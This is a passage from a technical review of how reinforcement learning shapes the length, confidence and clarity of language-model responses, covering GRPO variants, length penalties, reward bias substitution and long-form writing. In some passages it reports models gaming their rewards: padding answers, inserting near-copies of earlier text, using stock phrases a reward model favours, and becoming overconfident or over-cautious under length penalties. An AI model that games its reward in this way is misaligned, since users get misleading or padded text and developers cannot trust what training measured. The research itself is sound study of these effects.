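*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) proposes Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It replaces |yᵢ| with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, and no longer divides the advantage by the standard deviation. If the constant is 1,000, every token in the example gets a push of 0.001 up or down, whichever response it belongs to.

Summing over tokens without dividing by length is appropriate here because it follows from the goal of raising the average reward. The change in the log probability of a response is the sum of the changes for its tokens. DPO also uses this sum to estimate quality, so extra tokens can raise the estimate without making the response better.

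The team trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Responses got longer as the reward rose under both methods, so the division was not the only cause of growth. Only the GRPO responses kept growing after the reward had levelled off. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on test problems much shorter, with similar accuracy. But it changed two things at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

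Five public implementations of PPO contain the same division, though the PPO formula doesn't. The researchers suspect that it came from pre-training code, where it is harmless because every text fills a window of fixed length. A developer therefore can't tell from the formula alone whether an implementation includes the division.

### Which responses grow

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only*, measured the lengths of correct and wrong responses separately. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, correct responses grew only slightly, while wrong ones became shorter at first and then much longer.

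The researchers compared GRPO with a simpler method that samples responses from the current policy, checks them, and raises the probability of the correct ones. With this method, correct and wrong responses stayed similar in length. When the researchers also lowered the probability of the wrong responses, lengths grew as they had under GRPO. But accuracy was only 54% when training used just the correct responses, compared with 66% when it used both kinds and 71% with GRPO.

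This fits the idea that penalties on wrong responses drive the growth. But the team never ran GRPO without the division, so the experiment can't show that the division is responsible. Fewer responses were wrong as training went on, and the remaining wrong ones probably came from harder puzzles, which may also need longer attempts. The models could write at most 1,024 tokens, so the results may differ for longer texts.

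### Newer comparisons of averaging rules

Later work has not settled on one way to average the loss. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, adds up the loss on every token in a group of responses and divides by the group's total number of tokens. Like Dr. GRPO, it gives a token the same weight in a long response as in a short one. *Learning When to Think* (2026) uses DAPO's rule to train a model that can answer briefly or at length, because dividing by each response's own length would weaken learning from the long answers, which the model uses for the hardest problems.

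*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that DAPO consistently produced longer responses than GRPO, but not necessarily more accurate ones. The Dr. GRPO experiment might suggest the opposite effect on length, though DAPO also differs from GRPO in other ways. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) agrees better with Dr. GRPO, finding that with GRPO's rule, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote longer responses when it was wrong than when it was right.

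Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test in *Balanced Aggregation*, changing only the averaging rule. They point out that counting all tokens equally has its own bias. If a group contains a correct response of 100 tokens and a wrong one of 300, the wrong one gets three-quarters of the total weight in the update. Their rule averages over the tokens of correct and wrong responses separately, then weights each average by the number of responses it covers, so in this example each response gets half.

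They trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems and measured average accuracy on six mathematics and coding benchmarks at the end of training:

| Model and training set | Divide by each response's length | Divide by the group's tokens | Balanced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
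| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

GRPO's original rule beat the token-based one in three of the four cases, and the balanced rule did best in three, though most of the gaps are small. According to the researchers, counting all tokens equally works better when lengths vary widely but worse when correct and wrong responses differ in average length. Measuring both the variation in length and the difference in averages would therefore help a developer choose a rule.

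### From mathematics to prose

Nearly all the evidence on GRPO comes from mathematics, code and puzzles. The formula works the same way for prose, but it treats responses that score above the group's average like correct ones and those that score below it like wrong ones. In a poor 40-token answer about autumn leaves, each token gets five times the penalty it would get in an equally poor answer of 200 tokens. The policy could therefore learn to ramble when an answer is going badly.

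The size of the effect in prose is uncertain. A program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem gives the same score however long the working is, but a reward model or AI judge scores the whole text and may give higher scores to longer or shorter ones. That bias could easily outweigh the effect of the division. The division also hardly changes the responses' relative weights if they all have about the same length, as they might when the prompt asks for 200 words. However, the effect could last longer in prose than in mathematics. A model that solves every mathematics problem has no wrong answers left to lengthen, whereas a graded score for writing nearly always puts some responses below average.

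### Finding the cause of growing length

When GRPO made legal answers 86 words longer in the experiment described earlier, the cause could have been the reward, the averaging rule or both. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises developers to suspect the averaging rule if length rises while accuracy stays flat. That is a reasonable warning sign, but a reward that favours length would produce the same pattern. The guide recommends dividing by each response's own length, but Dr. GRPO removes that step, so developers also can't tell from the pattern whether to add the division or remove it.

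A more reliable test is to train again with the same starting model, prompts and reward, and to change only the averaging rule. Repeating both runs with a reward corrected for length then shows how much the reward contributes. Suppose responses average 200 words before training and these lengths afterwards:

| | Divide by response length | Divide by a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 320 words | 290 words |
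| Reward corrected for length | 240 words | 205 words |

Changing the rule removes 30 to 35 words and correcting the reward removes 80 to 85, so the reward is the main cause here. The developer should keep the division by the standard deviation the same in every run. Changing the divisor also changes the size of each update, so it is fairer to compare the models when they have moved equally far from the original than after the same number of steps. Measuring length separately for responses that score above and below the group's average also helps, because the growth may be confined to the low-scoring ones.

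For DPO, a developer can run the equivalent test by training two models on the same comparisons, one with the summed log-ratios and one with their average. If responses grow just as much with the average, the comparisons are probably the cause, and the developer can check whether balancing the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses affects the growth.

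## Penalising length: what changes besides the length

A developer can counter growth in response length, whatever its cause, by subtracting a length penalty from the reward. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) describes a model that learned to think before answering a wide range of requests. Without a length penalty, its answers grew rapidly while its thinking stayed about as long as before, which the paper attributes to reward hacking. With a penalty, both grew at a moderate pace and the answers stayed shorter.

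### Forms of penalty

A developer can penalise every token equally, penalise only length above a threshold, or penalise distance from a target length. For example, the first penalty could be 0.5 per 100 tokens. The second could start at 200 tokens and reach its maximum of 1 at 250. The third could depend on the distance from a 200-token target, measured as a share of that target.

| Tokens | Price per token | Threshold | Distance from target |
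|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 225 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |

A fixed penalty per token assumes that every extra token takes the reader the same effort. Nobody has to know the right length in advance, because the policy should stop when another sentence would add less value than the penalty subtracts. In the earlier example, where the content of n sentences was worth 6·ln(n) for one question and ln(n) for a simpler one, a penalty of 0.5 per sentence gives the best length for both, 12 sentences and 2. But this works only if the reward measures the content correctly and the penalty matches the reader's effort. With a penalty of 1 per sentence, the policy would answer the first question in 6 sentences, and the answer would be worth 7.8 instead of 8.9 after subtracting the reader's actual effort of 0.5 per sentence.

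If the reward doesn't capture what extra sentences add, a fixed length penalty keeps favouring shorter text. *LACONIC* (2026) warns that this can drive a policy towards extremely short responses, even when the developer only wants to keep the average length within a limit. *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends penalising each token as the model writes it, because a single deduction at the end gives a less immediate signal about whether to continue. That may help the policy learn faster, but someone still has to choose the size of the penalty.

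A penalty that starts at a threshold treats all lengths below it as equally good, which makes sense for preventing runaway responses. *Magistral* (2025) uses such a penalty to signal to the model that it is close to the maximum length. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) penalises only successful attempts, and only for tokens beyond the first 2,000 in each turn. A threshold of 200 tokens would not push a response towards the 40 words about autumn leaves that the parent wanted.

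A target requires someone to know the right length. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) takes it from a small set of validation examples and rewards a summary of length L by

exp(−|L − target| / target).

If the target is 100 tokens, summaries of 50 and 150 tokens both score 0.61, and one of 200 tokens scores 0.37. An empty summary also scores 0.37, so other parts of the reward have to make sure the model writes something. A single target is reasonable for summaries of one kind, but if the parent and the student both asked about leaves, it would be wrong for at least one of them.

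### When brevity is the easiest thing to improve

Even a tiny length penalty can have a large effect under GRPO. Suppose four responses to a prompt all earn 0.8 before the penalty, two with 150 tokens and two with 160. A penalty of 0.01 per 100 tokens makes their rewards differ by only 0.001. But GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so the shorter pair gets an advantage of +1 and the longer pair −1, just as they would if the difference were large. Exact ties are common when a program marks answers right or wrong. They are rare with a reward model, but a penalty can still decide the ranking when the scores are close.

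Subtracting a penalty also lets a policy make up for poor quality by being brief. At 0.5 per 100 tokens, a good answer of 200 tokens that earns 0.9 ends up with −0.1, while a useless one of 20 tokens that earns 0.2 ends up with 0.1. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, therefore multiply the reward by

1 / (1 + α · length / average length in the group).

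If these two answers form a group and α is 1, the good answer gets 0.32 and the useless one 0.17. Length also matters less when the reward is low, so a bad answer gains little from being short.

When Li and colleagues subtracted a penalty instead, responses shrank quickly and task performance fell at every penalty strength they tried. With the multiplied reward, a model solved 44.0% of problems from a 2024 mathematics competition using 8,760 tokens on average, compared with 41.0% and 12,885 tokens for ordinary GRPO. A fixed limit of about 4,000 tokens lowered accuracy to 32.5%. In chat training, the multiplied reward kept the gains of ordinary GRPO with shorter responses.

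Before multiplying a reward model's scores by a length penalty, the developer has to put them on a scale with a meaningful zero. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing in ordinary training, but it would considerably change the effect of a multiplied penalty. Multiplication also won't stop answers from losing something useful as they get shorter if the reward model doesn't give them a lower score for the loss.

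A length penalty that works for one model can also make training fail for another. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) applied the same penalty to two versions of a model, taken after 5,000 and 50,000 steps of pre-training. The later version became accurate and brief, but training failed for the earlier one, which had not yet learned to reach correct answers in responses of medium length. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) similarly reports that accuracy collapses once responses become shorter than the model needs.

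### Shorter, more confident and less accurate

These failures are easy to notice if the developer measures accuracy on the training task. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, looked for changes that such a check would miss. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, for 600 steps on general requests. The reward was

score from a Skywork reward model − λ · tokens / 100,

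and they trained four models at each of three values of λ: 0, 4 and 8.

Average length fell from 204 tokens at λ = 0 to 170 at λ = 8. Cutting 34 tokens raises a response's score by 1.36 at λ = 4 and by 2.72 at λ = 8. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a response that scores 1.36 higher than another has an 80% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 2.72 higher has a 94% chance. So at λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens raises the score as much as a very clear improvement in the text would.

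| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

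On TriviaQA, the models gave an answer and the probability that it was correct. At λ = 8 they were wrong more often, more confident, and worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 25 percentage points to 41. Training without the penalty barely changed any of these figures, so the penalty caused the damage. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty had made responses 17% shorter without doing harm.

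Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty removes hedging. Models tend to qualify and elaborate when they are uncertain, which takes words, and reward models tend to score confident text higher, so a model can raise its score in two ways by leaving out a hedge. Suppose the long answer about autumn leaves includes the sentence "Biologists still disagree about what the red pigment is for." At one token per word, the penalty for it is 0.8 at λ = 8, and the reward model may score the answer higher without it. If the model drops the sentence, the student won't learn that the question is open.

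This explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the growing gap came from wrong answers. A trivia answer takes only a few words, so a lack of space probably didn't cause the fall. The team did not test whether the reward for confidence had become more influential or whether the models refused more questions. The size of the drop is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. The changes at λ = 4 were of borderline statistical significance, and all twelve runs used the same small model and the same reward model.

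Other penalised models may change in other ways. The team cites an experiment by Miao and colleagues in which PPO with a length penalty led to over-cautious refusals. A length penalty might also encourage flattery by favouring responses that endorse the user's behaviour. In 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, after accounting for the model and the post. In the GRPO experiment, however, the penalised models were not significantly more likely to abandon an answer when a user questioned it.

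### Success, substitution and overcorrection

The shift from length to overconfidence is a case of reward bias substitution. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish substitution from other results by comparing models trained with and without a correction. They check whether quality improved and whether any unwanted feature changed other than the one the correction targets.

| Quality | No other unwanted feature changed | Another unwanted feature changed |
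|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The result at λ = 8 counts as harmful substitution if TriviaQA accuracy is the measure of quality and stated confidence is the other unwanted feature. The right-hand column includes every change, even a welcome one. A penalty that made a model briefer, better and less overconfident would count as a contaminated success, so a developer also needs to check whether each change is an improvement.

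The result can also depend on whether the correction is estimated from human choices or an AI judge's choices, because length may be linked to other features differently in each.

Developers usually evaluate a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of texts. The team proves that such a test cannot always distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every text. In their proof, each response has three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. Only quality matters, but the reward model's score is the sum of all three. A correction removes length from the score and leaves the other two. The features are uncorrelated in the test texts, so the correction appears to remove length and nothing else.

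Now the developer uses the corrected reward to train four different starting models. In each model's own responses, length goes with different things. Since the correction makes responses shorter, it also reduces whatever tends to come with length and increases whatever tends to come with brevity. With β at 1, each feature changes by the opposite of its correlation with length:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
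|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test texts, the reward model and the correction are the same in all four cases, so any score based on them is too. If a model's shorter responses were the more confident ones, the correlation in the first column would be negative and confidence would rise, as it did in the GRPO experiment.

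The theorem shows that such cases exist but does not show that they are common. Fixed tests do provide some information. In an experiment the team cites, the accuracy of ten reward models on one benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.61 with how well PPO training turned out. The proof also applies only when the test texts differ from the starting model's own responses. A developer who has samples from that model can estimate the outcome by weighting each one by exp(reward/β), though this becomes unreliable if training favours responses that the starting model rarely writes.

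A second theorem is that measuring quality and the unwanted features in responses from both trained models is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions. In practice, the developer needs a trustworthy measure of quality and can rule out substitution only for the features they have listed.

### Published corrections

Correcting the reward model instead of charging for length carries the same risk. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested Huang's calibration and the method of Fein and colleagues, which removes a direction from the model's features. Each of five reward models picked the best of 64 responses to general requests, with and without each correction. The figures show how often the corrected choice beat the uncorrected one, after an adjustment for length:

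| Reward model | Calibration | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration nearly eliminates the overall correlation between reward and length, but it improved the choices of only two of the five reward models, made those of two others worse and hardly changed those of the fifth. On mathematics problems, it lowered the accuracy of AllenAI's model from 71.5% to 67.9%. Removing the direction improved four of the models' choices on general requests but made those of AllenAI's model worse. Most of these effects are small. The comparison may favour removing a direction, because two of that method's inventors led the re-test, which used a single untuned setting for calibration.

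The team then reviewed 30 works on correcting biases in preference training. Five, including the two that the team re-tested, had evidence that quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve reported better responses from the trained model but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The other thirteen did not isolate or measure how the correction affected the quality of a trained model's responses. None measured the trained model's confidence.

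R-DPO, the version of DPO with a penalty per token, is one of the five. In one setting for Reddit summaries, the penalty lowered the win rate from about 56% to about 45%. Park's team had described this drop as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was. For most of the 30 works, the review shows only that nobody has looked for substitution, not that it happened.

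### Saying the same thing in fewer words

A model can also respond to a length penalty by packing the same content into fewer words. This sounds harmless, since copy-editors count low information density as a fault. But consider two ways to describe a leaf turning yellow:

> In autumn the tree breaks down the green pigment, and the yellow that was already there shows through.

> Autumn chlorophyll breakdown unmasks leaf yellows.

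The short version saves 12 words, worth about 1 at λ = 8. It says much the same thing, but most readers would find it harder to understand, and a four-year-old would not understand it at all.

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, looked for features of this kind in the writing of current models. Earlier research on reading had linked each of them to difficulty:

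- word pairs and longer sequences that are rare in human text
- long distances between words that depend on each other grammatically
- relative clauses without "that", such as "the book the professor wrote"
- stacks of three or more nouns
- nouns used as verbs, as in "calendar it"
- inanimate subjects with verbs that usually need a living one, such as a problem that "bites"

The sample contained 120 chats, 45 coding sessions and 980 school essays from 14 models. Nine of the models were at or near the frontier, from the Claude, GPT-5.6, GLM and Kimi families, and five were small open models. The comparison texts were film subtitles, Stack Exchange posts, Wikipedia and 2,934 highly rated essays by American school students.

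All nine stronger models used more rare word sequences and more inanimate subjects with such verbs than the students did. In conversation, most also used longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that" than the human texts. For chat and coding, the team had no separate human baseline for rare sequences, inanimate subjects or nouns used as verbs, so the human comparison for these features relies on the essays.

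To check whether the models were just discussing things that are hard to put simply, the team machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back. This mostly keeps the meaning but replaces the wording with more common forms. If a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model had another way to say the same thing. Most of the features became rarer, especially in chat and coding. Relative clauses with "that" became more common, which suggests that the models had been leaving out the optional "that".

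Translation tends to flatten any unusual style, so some of this change is probably not specific to AI writing. But the small Llama models changed much less than the frontier models. Among three versions of Olmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the effect was smallest for the pre-trained model, larger for the chat model and largest for the reasoning model. This suggests that something in the later stages of training contributes to the effect.

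Claude Opus 5.5 broke the trend, scoring lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of these features. The difference was clear in eight of them.

No readers took part in the study, so it shows that the texts contain features associated with difficulty, but not how much harder they are to understand. It also doesn't establish how coherent the texts are, because nearly all the measures apply within a sentence and the translation handled each sentence separately. A text with short dependencies and familiar word pairs could still fail to make a point, and a dense text could be well organised.

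### How a one-token charge changes grammar

Clark and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code encourages compression, because it rewards correct answers without rewarding clear ones, and models have limited room for text. To see whether pressure on length could have such an effect, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to turn structured descriptions of events into single English sentences. The reward was

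correctness · format − λ · tokens,

where correctness and format were each 1 or 0 and λ was 0, 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. They trained with and without a KL penalty, three times for each combination.

Most of the events allowed two correct sentences that differed by one token, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". People use both, but they are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict, because it helps the reader a little.

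Without a KL penalty, even a length penalty of λ = 0.01 per token made the models leave out "that" more than 98% of the time. When λ was 0, the rate varied from 0% to 100% between runs. The penalty per token is a hundredth of the reward for a correct sentence, but because both versions are correct, it is the only difference between their rewards. The experiment used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so the effect did not depend on magnifying small differences in reward.

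A KL penalty made the shift more gradual. Under the formula for the best policy, saving one token multiplies the odds of the shorter version by exp(λ/β), where λ is the length penalty per token and β is the weight of the KL penalty. With β at 0.04, a model that originally used both versions equally often would choose the shorter one 56% of the time at λ = 0.01, 68% at 0.03 and 92% at 0.1. A developer can use this formula to estimate how much a length penalty will affect choices that make no difference to the rest of the reward.

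The models also left out "that" after "sure" and "so", constructions that were not in the training data. The evidence that the effect extends to less similar choices is weak. Only one of the four tested shifted, from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof", and only without a KL penalty.

This is good evidence that a length penalty can change grammar even when nobody asks for denser prose. It does not show that such penalties caused the style of deployed models, because the researchers could not observe how those models were trained. The experiment also produced missing "that"s in single sentences, whereas the style of deployed models involves stacked nouns and odd verbs in long conversations. Preference training has mostly made responses longer, so the researchers suspect training with verifiable rewards instead. Other explanations are possible, such as AI judges that score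 the style highly. Because every output was a single sentence, the experiment could not test whether a length penalty affects coherence.

### Before keeping a penalty

The easiest check is to compare the size of the length penalty with the rewards. If responses to the same prompt usually score within 1 of each other and shortening a response by an ordinary amount raises its score by 2.72, length will outweigh most differences in quality. Comparing the spread of the rewards with and without the penalty also helps, because scaling up all the scores has the same effect as lowering β.

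The most important comparison is between the responses of two models that differ only in whether they were trained with the length penalty. Where training both is too expensive, Lamparth and colleagues suggest a short training run or best-of-n selection with a fixed model. A judge other than the reward model has to assess the quality of the responses. Tests of factual accuracy should include open-ended questions, because the multiple-choice scores in their experiment showed no problem.

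They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Hedges should be counted relative to length, because a shorter answer naturally contains fewer of them. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, addresses the opposite problem by penalising vague phrases. It allows a quota that grows with length, from one to three in captions of 150 to 300 words, and penalises only the excess. A developer could use a similar count to check whether hedges have disappeared faster than other words. Many hedges are padding, so removing "probably" from a correct answer improves it, but removing it from a wrong answer misleads the reader. Right and wrong answers should therefore be counted separately.

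To check clarity, the developer can count noun stacks and missing "that"s, then ask people from the intended audience to read both versions and answer questions about the content. If the shorter text takes them longer to understand, the penalty has saved tokens but made more work for the reader.

When quality has fallen, the developer can try several weaker penalties. If one of them gives better results than no penalty, the original was too strong. If none does, the extra text probably contained something readers needed, and changing the penalty's strength won't fix that. The developer should also repeat the comparison with a starting model from another family, because the same penalty can succeed with one model and fail with another.

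## Asking for a particular length and keeping long text coherent

A length penalty holds every response to one developer's idea of how much people are willing to read. Developers can instead leave length out of the general objective and train the model to follow whatever length the user asks for. The parent asking about autumn leaves can then request 50 words and the student 200.

In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), Yuan and colleagues at Meta point out that when a request doesn't specify a length, the model still learns a target length from comparisons of the answers.

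### Adding limits to comparisons

The team makes two new copies of each ordinary comparison, adding an instruction to answer within a certain number of words. In the first copy, the limit is 10 words above the length of the longer response, so both responses fit within it and the original choice stands. In the second, the limit falls between the two lengths, so the longer response exceeds it and loses. Suppose a labeller preferred the 200-word answer about leaves to the 40-word one. With a limit of 210 words the long answer still wins, but with a limit of 120 the short one does. The same two texts now appear with both outcomes, so the model has to take the limit into account.

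From 3,200 comparisons, the team dropped 223 with responses of almost equal length and turned the rest into 5,954 new ones. It then used DPO on the old and new comparisons together. To test the results, it added limits to 802 requests from AlpacaEval 2, setting each limit to the length of the shortest answer from three leading models of the time. A response over the limit lost automatically. Otherwise GPT-4 compared it with that shortest answer. These are the results for Llama-2-70B, and the last column follows from the other two:

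| Training | Over the limit | Win rate | Win rate when within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 62.6% | 0.6% | 2% |
| DPO | 65.8% | 4.6% | 13% |
| R-DPO (strongest penalty) | 45.0% | 7.7% | 14% |
| DPO with limits added | 7.1% | 13.6% | 15% |

Adding length limits to the comparisons nearly tripled DPO's win rate, but almost all of the gain came from more responses staying within the limits. Responses that were short enough won about as often under all three kinds of preference training.

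R-DPO's penalty made responses shorter in general but didn't teach the model to aim for a given length. When the team cut every length limit to a tenth of its original value, the models trained with DPO and R-DPO exceeded nearly all of the new limits. The model trained with length limits exceeded fewer than 10% of them, although most were under 50 words and most of the limits in its training were between 50 and 300 words.

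The method has no consistent effect on length when the request doesn't mention it. Compared with ordinary DPO, average responses went from 211 words to 220 for Llama-2-70B and from 188 to 158 for Llama-3-8B. The original comparisons, including any length bias they contain, still influence the default length.

### Maximum, minimum and exact lengths

A model's answer can stay within a word limit and still not help the user. When a user asked for help with their handwriting in 20 words or less, one of the trained models replied, "Yes, I'd be happy to help you improve your handwriting skills!" With a limit of 40 words, it gave advice about posture, grip and guidelines. The program that checks the limit would pass both answers.

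Yuan and colleagues did not train on minimum or exact lengths, which are harder in a different way because the model has to produce enough content. *LIFEBench* (2025), a test of length instructions, found that most models struggled to hit exact lengths, especially long ones. With maximums above 2,048 words, almost all models scored above 90, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had perfect scores. A model can meet such a maximum just by stopping early, so these scores are weak evidence that it can write a long text.

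### Default lengths and settings

Most people don't specify a length, so developers also need a default. OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The first version, from May 2024, included the default "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits", according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*. The instruction puts stated limits first but leaves the balance between thoroughness and efficiency to the model.

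Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), users can override some defaults only with an explicit instruction. Others, called guidelines, can also be overridden by hints in the context, so a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. If a default length works like this, mentioning a four-year-old should be enough to get a shorter answer. OpenAI sets defaults because behaviour becomes less predictable when a model has to work everything out from general principles. One of its examples is whether a request for code should get a detailed explanation or just the code. The document has changed since, but the summary of the August 2026 update in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions no change to the treatment of length.

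Developers using OpenAI's GPT-5 models can also set "verbosity" to low, medium or high, with medium as the default. This affects the amount of detail but sets no hard limit, according to OpenAI's help page on response length. A separate setting caps the number of tokens. In one example on the page, the prompt asks for a summary of about 80 words, and a cap of 120 tokens stops the model if it overruns. There is no setting for a minimum length, so developers have to ask for one in the prompt.

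Anthropic set a default for answer length in Claude 3's system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's message. In the passage that Yuan and colleagues quote, Anthropic tells the model to give concise answers to very simple questions and thorough answers to more complex, open-ended ones. This default does not take the reader into account. Yuan and colleagues knew of no systematic evaluation of such prompts.

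### Why long text is harder to keep coherent

A model asked for 2,000 words has many more opportunities to contradict itself than one asked for 200. At 20 words per sentence, a 200-word text has 10 sentences, or 45 pairs that could conflict. A 2,000-word text has 100 sentences and 4,950 pairs. The sentences in most of these pairs are far apart, so a model can make every sentence follow from the previous one and still contradict something on the first page.

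The problem can appear even in short texts. The case studies in *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) include a 400-word ghost story by the paper's model. The request specified clear logic. In the first paragraph, the narrator remembers their mother humming lullabies and rocking them to sleep throughout their childhood. In the second, she died giving birth to the narrator. Each sentence is fine by itself. The model had planned the death in childbirth before it started writing, and had also noted that it should check for logical inconsistencies.

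Long texts also tend to drift from the topic, lose their structure and repeat themselves. A model that runs out of material at 1,200 words when asked for 2,000 can easily fill the gap by restating earlier points.

Training helps less with these problems as texts get longer. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so if a contradiction on page four pulls the reward below the group's average, the sound paragraphs on the first three pages become less likely too. Imitation is also difficult because good examples of very long answers are expensive. Developers often have other language models write them, which limits the quality that the new model can learn.

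### Separate rewards for length, quality and format

Wu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning without example answers. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, a pre-trained model, with GRPO on requests that needed long answers, allowing up to 14,000 tokens per answer. The reward had three parts.

For the first, another language model estimates a suitable range of lengths for each request. If L is the length of the response in words, the length reward is

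- 1, if L is within the range
- L / lower limit, if the response is too short
- (maximum − L) / (maximum − upper limit), if it is too long.

A request for a high-school essay gets a range of 800 to 1,000 words. If the request specifies a word count, the range extends 10% either side of it, so a 2,000-word essay should have 1,800 to 2,200 words. "No more than 2,000 words" becomes 1,800 to 2,000, which treats the maximum as a target. A good 500-word answer would meet that limit but score only 0.28.

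The second part is a reward model trained on human comparisons of writing, which is supposed to cover fluency, coherence and helpfulness. The third checks the format and penalises passages that are too similar. The team added this penalty because models can easily reach a target length by writing nearly identical paragraphs. To combine the three rewards, the team puts them on the same scale within each group of responses and weights them equally.

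Two other changes helped. Before reinforcement learning, the model had extra pre-training on 30 billion tokens, mostly from books. It also learned to plan its answer in a separate passage before writing. The team measured the effect of removing these steps:

| Version | WritingBench | Meeting length requirements | Arena-Write rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.69 | 8.5 | 1447 |
| No extra pre-training | 8.12 | 7.4 | 1221 |
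| No extra pre-training or planning | 8.04 | 7.0 | 668 |

The first two columns are scores out of 10. Arena-Write is the team's own collection of 100 writing requests, and its ratings work like chess ratings. Planning made by far the largest difference on Arena-Write. The team never trained a model with any of the three rewards removed, so these experiments don't show how much each contributed or whether the repetition penalty was necessary.

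The Arena-Write ratings may also overstate the model's writing ability, because the team built its writing reward model from Qwen2.5-72B, the same model that judged the comparisons. But human annotators also preferred the finished model's answers to those of DeepSeek-R1 and the much larger Qwen3-235B.

Even with the repetition penalty, the model sometimes reached the required length by inserting slightly altered copies of earlier passages. It also learned to open stories with stock phrases such as "Early morning" and to add unnecessary sophisticated terms, because the writing reward model scored both highly. The team strengthened its checks for repetition, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

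### What long-form benchmarks measure

Benchmarks for long writing give only indirect evidence about how coherence changes with length. LIFEBench's length scores don't depend on whether the text makes sense. WritingBench measures coherence only as far as the five criteria for each request cover it.

Zhao and colleagues report WritingBench scores for newer models in their work on Writer-R1. On requests with a length requirement, the general-purpose models scored within 0.02 of their overall averages, on a scale from 0 to 1. This doesn't show that models write long texts as well as short ones, because the requirement can be for a short text, and the scores don't separate requests for 300 words from requests for 3,000. Nearly all the models met length requirements less well than format requirements. Kimi-K2, for example, scored 0.86 for length and 0.90 for format. In the same tests, LongWriter-Zero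 scored 0.80 overall, below Kimi-K2 and both of the much smaller Writer-R1 models.

Arena-Write has more long texts, since 40% of its requests call for over 2,000 words. The judge is told to consider relevance, clarity, originality, detail and tone, but isn't told to look for contradictions. A padded essay could do well, because the judge also considers whether the answer has enough length and detail, and is told to allow repetition that is "properly justified".

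To measure how coherence changes with length, a developer could ask a model for the same essay at 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 words, then have readers mark every contradiction and repeated point. Counting these per 1,000 words would show whether the longer essays are less coherent or just have more faults because they are longer.

### Treating the limit as pass or fail

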